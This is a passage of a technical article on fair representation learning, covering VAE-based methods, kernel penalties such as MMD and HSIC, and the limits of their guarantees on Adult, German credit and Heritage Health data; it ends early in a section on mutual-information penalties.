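# Variational and mutual-information regularisers for fair representations: what they guarantee and what they do not

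## What is a fair representation meant to do?

A fair representation is a re-encoding of data about people that carries little or no information about a sensitive attribute $S$, such as sex or age. The data holder converts each original record $X$ (income, schooling, address, medical history) into a list of numbers $Z$ and shares $Z$ instead. If $Z$ is statistically independent of $S$, any model that uses only $Z$ will give positive decisions to each group at the same rate. One family of methods tries to achieve this independence with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress data into random codes and rebuild the data from them. These methods add a penalty during training when the codes depend on $S$.

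A data producer sees $X$ and $S$, builds the encoder and releases $Z$. Data consumers then train models on $Z$ for their own downstream tasks, such as predicting loan defaults or insurance claims. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, make the producer responsible for fairness, so that any consumer can use the data safely. The producer often doesn't know what the tasks will be. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider third parties with unknown objectives, and McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, point out that the producer can learn a fair representation without seeing the labels $Y$ that consumers will predict. *FARE* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which even a consumer who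 tries to discriminate should be unable to.

This division of labour is the main reason to use fair representations. An organisation that makes one known decision has simpler options, such as adjusting the finished model's outputs for each group. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) describes the separation between the two parties as the one advantage that remains unique to the approach. A representation that is fair only for the task its producer had in mind therefore lacks the approach's main advantage.

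### Why deleting the column fails

If we delete $S$ from the table and release the rest, the remaining columns can still reveal $S$. Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, and two groups of equal size, with 80% of people with $S=1$ and 20% of people with $S=0$ living in North. Without the $S$ column, anyone can still guess $S$ from the postcode and be right 80% of the time. A lender who has never seen $S$ and approves only applicants from North approves 80% of the $S=1$ group and 20% of the $S=0$ group.

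Cerrato and colleagues give a real version of this example, the correlation between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. Adult, a census dataset widely used in this field, has one column for sex and another for family relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife" (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996). Deleting the relationship column as well as the sex column would help a little, but occupation, marital status and working hours would remain, and each contains some information about sex and is also useful for predicting income. A fair representation is an attempt to keep the useful information in all these columns and remove the rest.

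### Measuring unequal decisions

Write $\hat Y = 1$ for a positive decision, such as an approved loan, and $Y = 1$ for a good true outcome, such as a loan repaid. The parity gap compares how often the two groups receive a positive decision:

$$\text{parity gap} = \left|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0)\right|$$

Demographic parity means a gap of zero. Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups:

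$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1, Y = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0, Y = 1)$$

Equalised odds requires this and also the same equation with $Y=0$, which makes the false-positive rates equal as well. Some invented counts for a lender show how the definitions come apart:

| | Group $S=0$ | Group $S=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 24 |
| Would default | 50 | 70 |
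| Would default, and approved | 10 | 7 |
| All approved | 50 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The parity gap is $|0.31 - 0.50| = 0.19$. Equal opportunity holds, because the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. Equalised odds fails, because the approval rates among people who would default are 20% and 10%. Approving 14 such people instead of 7 in the group with the 10% rate would satisfy equalised odds but leave a parity gap of 0.12, since the groups repay at different rates. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would still have a parity gap of 0.20.

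Work on fair representations mostly targets the parity gap, for the practical reason that its formula doesn't contain $Y$. A producer who doesn't know the task can't compute the other two gaps.

### The first method

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey, traces the idea to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. They imagined an impartial party who builds the encoding and vendors who build classifiers on top of it. Their method places $K$ prototypes $v_1, \dots, v_K$ in the space of the original data, like $K$ invented people. Each real person $x$ gets $K$ weights that add up to one, with larger weights on nearer prototypes ($d$ is a distance):

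$$P(Z = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(x, v_k))}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d(x, v_j))}$$

Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The fairness loss is the difference between the two groups' average weights on each prototype, summed over the prototypes. The other two losses are the errors in reconstructing $x$ and in predicting a label $y$ from the weights.

On the Adult test data, the groups' average weights on any prototype differed by only 0.0027 at most. Zemel and colleagues also trained the representation with income as the label and then used it to predict age. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap, with sex as $S$, fell by more than 97%.

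But the fairness loss only equalises averages. Suppose there are two prototypes, and everyone with $S=0$ has weight 0.5 on the first, while half the people with $S=1$ have weight 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages match, so the fairness loss is zero. But a consumer who approves everyone with a weight above 0.8 on the first prototype approves half the people with $S=1$ and nobody with $S=0$. Zemel and colleagues note that their argument that equal averages lead to fair decisions depends on linear classification. It requires the consumer's probability of approving someone to be a weighted sum of that person's $K$ weights, which rules out thresholds. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, most recently in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

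### Measuring information

A producer who doesn't know who the consumers will be needs a measure that detects every kind of dependence between $Z$ and $S$. Mutual information is such a measure, and we can compute it by hand for the town with two postcodes, where $Z$ is the postcode.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s) \ln P(s)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two groups of equal size give $H(S) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the most that a two-valued attribute can have. Anyone who learns the postcode is left with an 80/20 guess, whose entropy is about 0.500 nats. Write $H(S \mid Z)$ for this remaining uncertainty, averaged over the values of $Z$. Mutual information is the reduction:

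$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

The mutual information $I(Z;S)$ is about 0.193 nats in the town. It is zero exactly when $Z$ and $S$ are independent, and it never exceeds $H(S)$.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$, as an average log-ratio:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions match, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, from the actual joint distribution of $Z$ and $S$ to the one they would have if they were independent:

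$$I(Z;S) = D_{KL}\big(P(z,s) \,\|\, P(z)P(s)\big)$$

This second form matters because the penalties that trainers can actually compute are mostly built from KL divergences.

Total variation distance is easier to picture. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event $A$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

The total variation distance between the two groups' postcode distributions is 0.6, and the event that gives this difference is "lives in North". The parity gap is also 0.6 for the lender who approved all applicants from North and no others.

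### Nothing downstream can add information

The reason to put the effort into $Z$, and not into each consumer's model, is a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a consumer computes $\hat Y$ from $Z$ alone, then

$$I(\hat Y; S) \le I(Z; S)$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that the pair $(Z, \hat Y)$ carries about $S$ splits in two ways:

$$I(Z;S) + I(\hat Y; S \mid Z) = I(\hat Y;S) + I(Z;S \mid \hat Y)$$

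The second term on the left is zero because $\hat Y$ is independent of $S$ given $Z$. The second term on the right can't be negative, so $I(\hat Y;S)$ is at most $I(Z;S)$.

The inequality places no limit on the size of the consumer's model, and the consumer's motives make no difference. Biased training labels don't break it either. A consumer might train on decades of prejudiced loan decisions, but for a new applicant the finished model is still a function of $Z$, and if $Z$ is independent of $S$ then so is the prediction, as Cerrato and colleagues also observe. (Turning a small but nonzero $I(Z;S)$ into a ceiling on the parity gap takes a further calculation.)

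The theorem applies only when the consumer uses $Z$ alone, so it does not cover a lender who combines $Z$ with the applicant's postcode from another source. It also concerns the true mutual information in the population the consumer serves, and a low estimate from a training sample does not guarantee that the true value is low.

A producer can also achieve $I(Z;S)=0$ trivially by releasing the same $Z$ for everyone, but then nobody can predict anything from $Z$. The producer therefore has to balance low $I(Z;S)$ against keeping $Z$ informative about $X$, or about $Y$ if a label is available. When $Y$ and $S$ are correlated, as in the table of borrowers, some of that conflict is unavoidable.

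### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE as a general way to model data, with no connection to fairness.

1. The encoder, a neural network with parameters $\phi$, takes $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, so each person gets a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point.
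2. The VAE samples one code from the cloud, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. This sampled $z$ is the latent variable. Because all the randomness sits in $\epsilon$, the training algorithm can work out how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the result.
3. The decoder, a second network with parameters $\theta$, takes $z$ and outputs a distribution over records, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. For yes-or-no features this is just a probability for each feature.

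There is one more ingredient, the prior $p(z)$. This is a distribution over codes that the designer fixes in advance, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\left[\ln p_\theta(x \mid z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}$$

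averaged over the training records. The reconstruction term is high when the decoder gives high probability to the record that went in, which requires codes that tell people apart. The divergence term charges for that. With Gaussians the charge has an exact formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ per coordinate. A coordinate with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ costs about 0.82 nats. A coordinate with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ costs nothing, but if everyone's code looks like that, it carries no information about anyone.

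Why this objective and not some other? Ideally one would maximise $\ln p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability that the whole model gives to the data, but computing it means integrating over every possible code. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), a tutorial by the same two researchers, derives the way round this. For any code $z$, $p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z \mid x)$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\ln q_\phi(z \mid x)$, and averaging over the encoder's distribution gives

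$$\ln p_\theta(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is always less than or equal to the quantity of interest. It is a variational bound, meaning a computable expression that uses a learned distribution to bound, from above or below, a quantity nobody can compute. The gap is small when the encoder's distribution is close to $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, the exact distribution of codes given the record. Penalties on mutual information also rely on variational bounds, and the tightness of those bounds matters too.

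$S$ does not appear in this objective. If sex helps the decoder reconstruct a census record, training a plain VAE encourages the representation to encode it, and the divergence term penalises information about sex at the same rate as any other information. Fairness requires an extra term, such as a bound on $I(Z;S)$ or the kernel distance between groups that Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) subtract from the objective in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*.

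### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets that Zemel and colleagues used in 2013.

| Dataset | People | Task | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age or sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital in a given year | Age (over 65) |

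Adult is an extract from the 1994 US census. According to KDnuggets' *Heritage Health Prize launched* (2011), Heritage Health comes from a $3 million contest, opened in April 2011, to predict who would go to hospital and for how long. Papers use different versions of the data. For example, Luo and colleagues take gender as the sensitive attribute in the health data and predict the Charlson Index, a score for a patient's other illnesses.

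German credit is the weakest of the three datasets. The standard version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), has 20 features per person and severe errors in the description of its codes. The corrected release, *South German Credit* (2019), dates the loans to 1973–75 and reports that bad credits, 300 of the 1,000, are heavily oversampled. The column that appears to record sex gives single men and non-single women the same code, so nobody can recover sex from it. Cerrato and colleagues nevertheless use gender as the sensitive attribute on this dataset. Louizos and colleagues list gender as the sensitive attribute for German credit and age for Adult. The 2013 paper whose data splits they reuse has the two the other way round, so their listing may be a slip.

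The German credit dataset is also small. With a test set of 200 people, split evenly between two groups with approval rates near one half, the parity gap has a standard error of about 0.07, so small differences between methods mean very little.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes the promise of fair representations as data that other parties could, in principle, use without any risk of disparate outcomes. It also warns that consumers with more powerful models than the producer's may recover the sensitive attribute from data that seemed free of it. The producer computes a penalty during training, using one sample of people and one approximation to dependence on the sensitive attribute, but consumers later use the data for other tasks and other people, possibly with better models. Does a penalty applied during training limit unfairness in models built later?

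## How does a kernel penalty separate the latent code from the attribute?

Louizos and colleagues turn the VAE into the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) in two steps. They first redesign the model so that the code does not need to carry $S$, then subtract a penalty for any remaining dependence on $S$.

### Giving the decoder the attribute

A plain VAE's code tends to carry sex because the decoder has nothing else to work from. The VFAE hands $s$ to the decoder separately. Its model of the data has two independent sources, the attribute and the code:

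$$z \sim p(z), \qquad x \sim p_\theta(x \mid z, s)$$

The encoder receives $s$ too, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x, s)}\left[\ln p_\theta(x \mid z, s)\right] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The prior $p(z)$ is the same for every group. In the relationship column of the Adult dataset, a decoder that sees only the code can tell "Husband" from "Wife" only if the code records the person's sex. A decoder that also receives sex as $s$ just needs the code to record that the person is a spouse. Storing sex in the code as well would increase the penalty for diverging from the shared prior without improving reconstruction, so training tends to remove it.

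The model assumes that $z$ and $s$ are independent, but the encoder can violate this assumption. Averaging the encoder's output over everyone in group $s$ gives the distribution $q_\phi(z \mid s)$. Consumers receive draws from $q_\phi(z \mid s=0)$ and $q_\phi(z \mid s=1)$, and nothing in the objective forces these two distributions to match.

### How the label brings the attribute back

A model trained without labels can also throw away what consumers need. Louizos and colleagues warn that when $S$ and $Y$ are correlated, the code may end up random or degenerate with respect to $Y$. So they add a second layer. The representation is now $z_1$, and the model generates it from the label $y$ and a second latent variable $z_2$, which stands for everything in $z_1$ that the label doesn't explain:

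$$y \sim p(y), \quad z_2 \sim p(z_2), \quad z_1 \sim p_\theta(z_1 \mid z_2, y), \quad x \sim p_\theta(x \mid z_1, s)$$

The encoder runs the other way, computing $z_1$ from $x$ and $s$. A classifier then predicts $y$ from $z_1$, and another network computes $z_2$ from $z_1$ and $y$. If a person's label is missing, the model uses the classifier's prediction instead. An extra term in the objective rewards correct predictions for people whose labels are known, and all the networks train together.

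The second layer makes the code useful, but it can also reintroduce information about the attribute. If $z_1$ recorded only whether each borrower in the earlier table would repay, a consumer could use it to reproduce the parity gap of 0.20. Whatever the prior, a code that predicts $Y$ perfectly must have different distributions in groups whose repayment rates differ. The VFAE therefore adds a penalty that compares $q_\phi(z_1 \mid s=0)$ and $q_\phi(z_1 \mid s=1)$ directly.

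### Maximum mean discrepancy

The fairness loss of Zemel and colleagues compares the groups' averages on $K$ weights. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their averages on a much longer list of features. Let $\psi(z)$ be some list of features of a code, and take the squared distance between the two groups' average lists. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form $\psi(z) \cdot \psi(z')$. A kernel $k(z,z')$ is a function that gives this product directly, even when the list is infinitely long. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

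$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $w$ sets how far apart two codes can be and still count as similar. With $N_0$ codes $z_i$ from one group and $N_1$ codes $z'_j$ from the other, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{N_0^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(z_i, z_{i'}) + \frac{1}{N_1^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(z'_j, z'_{j'}) - \frac{2}{N_0 N_1}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z'_j)$$

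The kernel penalty adds the average similarity between latent codes within each of the two groups, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the groups. The VFAE subtracts $\beta$ times this penalty from its objective, and the producer chooses $\beta$. If $S$ has more than two values, the penalty compares each group with the whole population.

The formula catches the case that defeated the 2013 method, in which everyone with $S=0$ has weight 0.5 and people with $S=1$ are split between 0.1 and 0.9. With $w = 0.4$ the similarities are $k = 0.607$ at distance 0.4 and $k = 0.135$ at distance 0.8, so

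$$\text{MMD}^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.135) - 2(0.607) \approx 0.35$$

The penalty depends heavily on the kernel width, though. With $w = 4$, the penalty for the same codes is 0.00007, yet a consumer who approves everyone above 0.8 still has a parity gap of 0.5. Shrinking all the codes tenfold would have the same effect on the penalty as widening the kernel tenfold.

Computing $k$ for every pair of people in a training batch can be slow, so Louizos and colleagues replace the infinite feature list with $D = 500$ random features,

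$$\psi_j(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j \cdot z + b_j)$$

where each $\omega_j$ comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/w$ and each $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The product of two people's feature lists then approximates $k$, and the penalty only needs each group's average on 500 numbers. They describe this as fairly accurate and typically much faster. (By a count of multiplications, it should save time only in batches of more than 500 people, and theirs had 100.)

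### What the experiments found

Louizos and colleagues trained the VFAE on Adult, German credit and Heritage Health, and tested how much information about $S$ remained in the codes with two probes, a logistic regression (linear) and a random forest (non-linear). On Adult, the 2013 method had the highest accuracy and the lowest parity gap, but the random forest could recover the attribute from its codes. The VFAE removed the attribute most effectively. On German credit, neither probe beat chance for any method.

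The Health dataset is less informative than its size suggests. Only 15% of the patients went to hospital, and every classifier predicted "no" for everyone, so the parity gap was zero whatever the codes contained. However, both probes recovered some information about age without the MMD penalty, and only the random forest did with it.

These results appear mostly as charts. Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, reran the model on the same data splits and printed numbers. Their "score gap" is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which I give here in percentage points:

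| | German: accuracy | German: score gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: score gap | Adult: linear probe for $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 71.1% | – | 75.0% | – | 67.0% |
| VFAE without MMD | 72.4% | 2.7 | 82.0% | 5.4 | 66.1% |
| VFAE with MMD | 72.7% | 0.6 | 81.3% | 2.5 | 67.4% |

The penalty more than halved the gap on Adult and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The last column shows that the linear probe did no better than guessing even on the codes with the larger gap, so a probe's failure doesn't rule out a gap. On German credit, the predictions barely beat always guessing the majority class, and the test set is too small for the change in the gap to be strong evidence.

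Botros and Tomczak use sex as the attribute for Adult and age for German credit. A figure in the original VFAE paper also labels the Adult groups as male and female, so the attribute in its Adult results is almost certainly sex, despite the description in the text.

The MMD penalty also requires group labels. When Botros and Tomczak kept the attribute for only 5% of people, the penalty reduced the gap on the Adult dataset from 11.4 to 8.1 points, while a penalty based on mutual information reduced it to 5.6.

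Two further experiments were not about fairness, but they give clearer measurements. The first used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The attribute was the product category, and the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative in a category whose labels the model had not seen. The VFAE predicted sentiment better than a rival adversarial method on 9 of the 12 pairs of categories. Across the 12 pairs, the random forest identified the category with accuracy between 0.533 and 0.562 and the linear probe between 0.562 and 0.599, where chance is 0.5. But a consumer could use a probe as a decision rule. With two groups of equal size, a probe with accuracy $a$ has a parity gap of $2a - 1$, so 0.599 means a gap of about 0.20.

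The second experiment used Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people's faces under five lighting directions. The task was to identify the person, and the attribute was the lighting:

| | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, linear probe | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.78 |
| VFAE codes | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.846 |

Removing the lighting made faces easier to identify, as one would hope when the attribute is irrelevant to the task, but the removal was far from complete. If the five directions are equally common, chance accuracy is only 20%. Fano's inequality, which converts prediction accuracy into a minimum amount of information, then implies that the codes carry at least 0.32 nats about the lighting. That is more than the 0.193 nats that the postcode carries about $S$ in the town with two postcodes, and that postcode is clearly not a fair representation.

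### What a small MMD allows

An equivalent definition, given by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, shows what a value of MMD promises:

$$\text{MMD} = \max_{\|f\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}[f(Z) \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(Z) \mid S=1]\big)$$

The maximum runs over functions in the kernel's function space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and their limits. The norm $\|f\|$ is large for functions that are tall or that vary quickly compared with the kernel width. It follows that for any scoring function $f$ in the space,

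$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(Z) \mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(Z) \mid S=1]\big| \le \|f\| \cdot \text{MMD}$$

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions it compares are identical. Therefore, if the exact MMD is zero, $Z$ is independent of $S$ and every consumer of $Z$ has a parity gap of zero.

A small but nonzero MMD guarantees much less. Suppose the codes are numbers on a grid with spacing 0.1, running from 0 to 9.9. People with $S=0$ are spread evenly over the 50 even grid points (0, 0.2, 0.4, ...), and people with $S=1$ are spread evenly over the 50 odd ones (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, ...). With a kernel width of 1, each person has almost exactly the same average similarity to both groups, so the terms in the formula nearly cancel. $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.0002 and MMD is about 0.014, out of a maximum of 1.41. But a consumer who multiplies the code by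 10 and checks whether the result is odd can identify everyone's group without error. A lender who approves only the odd codes has a parity gap of 1.

The inequality still holds here, but it doesn't help. A function that is 0 on the even points and 1 on the odd ones must have a norm of at least $1/0.014 \approx 71$, whereas a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. For yes-or-no decisions, the inequality sets no limit on the parity gap at all, because such decisions jump from 0 to 1 and every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is smooth. The problem also occurs beyond this grid. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that, for a broad class of kernels, one can construct clearly different distributions with an arbitrarily small MMD by making them differ at a high enough frequency.

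Estimating from batches makes such differences even harder to detect. The formula includes each person's similarity to themselves, which biases the estimate upwards. For 50 people from each of two identical groups, spread over the same range as the grid, the estimate averages about 0.03, roughly 150 times the grid's true value.

The encoder's noise makes a VFAE less likely to learn a grid like this. Codes 0.1 apart stay distinguishable only if the noise is much smaller than the spacing, say $\sigma = 0.02$, and the divergence term adds at least 3.4 nats to the loss for a coordinate that precise. Training will favour such a coordinate only if the precision improves reconstruction or prediction by more than that. The protection also depends on what the producer releases. Louizos and colleagues made their predictions from noisy samples of the code and found that the noise helped with invariance.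 A producer who released the means $\mu$ would remove that noise, and the penalty on the samples does not guarantee anything about the means.

Random features add another weakness. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ, matching them on any finite list of averages still leaves some other average that differs. An encoder could therefore match the groups' averages on 500 fixed cosine features exactly and still separate the groups. Drawing new features at every training step avoids this, because the penalty averaged over all possible draws is the exact kernel penalty. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) deletes the directions in which the groups' average random features differ, so it too achieves independence only with respect to the chosen features.

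### Attributes that are not groups

MMD compares groups, so a producer who wants codes independent of age in years has to cut age into bands first. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) removes this step. It is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of $Z$ and $S$ and the one they would have if they were independent, just as mutual information is a KL divergence between the same two distributions. From $n$ people the estimate is

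$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K H L H)$$

Here $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of codes, $L$ holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and $H$ subtracts averages. The result is large when people with similar codes tend to have similar ages.

*Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) applied this penalty to a model's predictions with real-valued attributes. With suitable kernels, HSIC captures every kind of dependence, but *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) uses a linear kernel on the predictions for convenience, which targets only what the paper calls fairness in expectation. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) added HSIC to a VAE. Its model includes the VFAE as a special case and can improve on it by the VFAE's own measures.

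For two groups with shares $p_0$ and $p_1$, and a kernel on $S$ that is 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals $2p_0^2p_1^2\,\text{MMD}^2$. The same difference between groups therefore incurs a penalty about 28 times smaller when a minority group is 5% of the population than when the groups are equal in size.

### A penalty without sampling

The VFAE estimates its penalty from one random code per person, which adds noise to the bias already described. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, avoid sampling with a method called FairDisCo. For two groups, their penalty is

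$$2p_0^2p_1^2 \int \big|q_\phi(z \mid s=0) - q_\phi(z \mid s=1)\big|^2 dz$$

Each $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ is an average of Gaussians, one per person, and the integral of a product of two Gaussians has an exact formula, so training can compute the penalty for a batch from the encoder's means and standard deviations. Liu and colleagues also show that an exactly computed MMD would have almost the same formula, except that $w^2$ is added to the encoder's variances. Their penalty is in effect an MMD whose kernel has zero width, so the encoder's noise determines which codes count as close. On the grid with $\sigma = 0.02$, neighbouring codes would barely overlap, and the penalty would be about as large as for groups that are far apart.

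On Adult, FairDisCo reached a parity gap of 0.0064, and a random forest probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.503. AUC is the chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. At roughly that level of fairness, FairDisCo's AUC for predicting income was 14.9% and 13.5% higher than those of the two best competitors. On Health, all the methods had small parity gaps, between 0 and 0.0015, because the task has little to do with the attribute.

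But the new penalty also depends on scale. Doubling every code and its noise loses no information, yet in the eight dimensions that Liu and colleagues used, it divides the penalty by $2^8 = 256$. Only the prior discourages this. They also prove that, for bounded densities, a multiple of their distance is a lower bound on $I(Z;S)$. They present this as an advantage because it makes the distance a tighter measure, but a producer who wants a guarantee needs an upper bound, since a small distance does not imply small mutual information.

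Liu and colleagues call their measure distance covariance, but statisticians normally use that name for a measure that compares the distances between pairs of people's codes with the distances between their attribute values. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses the standard version, which is zero only under independence and is closely related to HSIC. It also applies the measure within each outcome class, giving a penalty that is zero exactly when $Z$ is independent of $S$ given $Y$. When this penalty is zero, equalised odds holds for any consumer who predicts the same $Y$ from $Z$ alone. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) also develops a conditional version.

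### Penalising detectability

How small does an MMD have to be? The number alone doesn't tell us, because the same value can be obvious in codes that vary little and undetectable in codes that vary a lot. Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, therefore penalise the power of a statistical test, meaning the probability that it would detect a difference between the groups. They imagine a test that splits the data into $b$ blocks of $B$ people per group and averages the MMD estimates. Its power is approximately

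$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{b}\,\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}} - t_\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, $V_B$ is the variance of the estimate in one block, and $t_\alpha$ is set by the accepted rate of false alarms. Training reduces this power for the sensitive groups while raising it for the classes that the code should predict, and adds an ordinary classification loss. There is no VAE, so no prior fixes the scale of the codes. To stop the encoder from hiding information at a scale that one kernel would miss, Deka and Sutherland use Gaussian kernels of several widths. A second version compares the groups within each label class and targets equalised odds.

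With enough regularisation, neural-network probes did no better than always guessing the majority group on Adult, Health and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida. Deka and Sutherland then ran an MMD test with a kernel trained to find any remaining difference between the groups' codes. This test was far more sensitive to leakage than probe accuracy, so a probe that does no better than a majority guess does not show that the groups' codes have the same distribution. Their Adult result also needs care because sex and income are statistically independent in the test set, though strongly related in the training set, so even a perfect predictor of income would have had no parity gap.

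Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, take the maximum over a parametric family of functions instead of the kernel's function space. They derive how the resulting distance relates to the fairness of a prediction model built on the representation.

The most recent comparison comes from Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*. Their method learns which dimensions of the code mostly carry the attribute, keeps those away from the classifier, and applies an HSIC penalty to the rest. The model consists of an encoder and a classifier for one known task, with no decoder to rebuild the original records. For each method they chose the setting with the lowest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative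 ones. CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities, with sex as the attribute and "attractive" as the label. The parity gaps are in percentage points:

| | Adult: parity gap | Adult: average precision | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.4 | 76.7 | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 73.1 | 37.1 | 80.4 |
| HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 73.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 |
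| FairSplit | 1.0 | 72.9 | 18.3 | 80.4 |

The difference between the last two rows on Adult is within the variation between training runs, but on CelebA it is clear. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound for classifiers that compute their scores as weighted sums of the code's $d$ remaining dimensions:

$$\text{gap in mean scores} \le c\,B\sqrt{Kd}\,\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

$B$ is the largest weight, $K$ is the number of classes, and $c$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ divided by the smallest group's share of the population. The HSIC in this bound uses linear kernels, so it compares only the groups' average codes, and the bound applies to average scores before a threshold turns them into decisions. The bound does not cover consumers with non-linear models. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on the dimensions that their method had kept as fair, and the probe could still recover the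 attribute.

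## How is mutual information with the attribute penalised during training?

Mutual information avoids two problems of the kernel penalties. It has no width to choose, and stretching or shrinking the codes leaves it unchanged. But nobody can compute it exactly while training a network. In terms of the encoder it is

$$I(Z;S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln q(z)\big]$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the distribution of codes within group $s$ and $q(z)$ is their distribution over everyone. The encoder supplies $q(z \mid x)$, one Gaussian for each record. To get $q(z \mid s)$ we have to average these Gaussians over the whole group, and the expected logarithm of such an average has no formula. A producer can let the training set stand in for the population, but then the calculation for a single code is a sum over tens of thousands of people, and every update to the encoder changes all the terms.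 Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, do these sums only to evaluate a finished encoder.

When the variables take few values, mutual information can be estimated by counting how often each combination of values occurs. *MIFair* (2026), which regularises a classifier during training, estimates its penalty from these counts in each batch. Counting fails for a code made of ten real numbers, because no two people have the same code.

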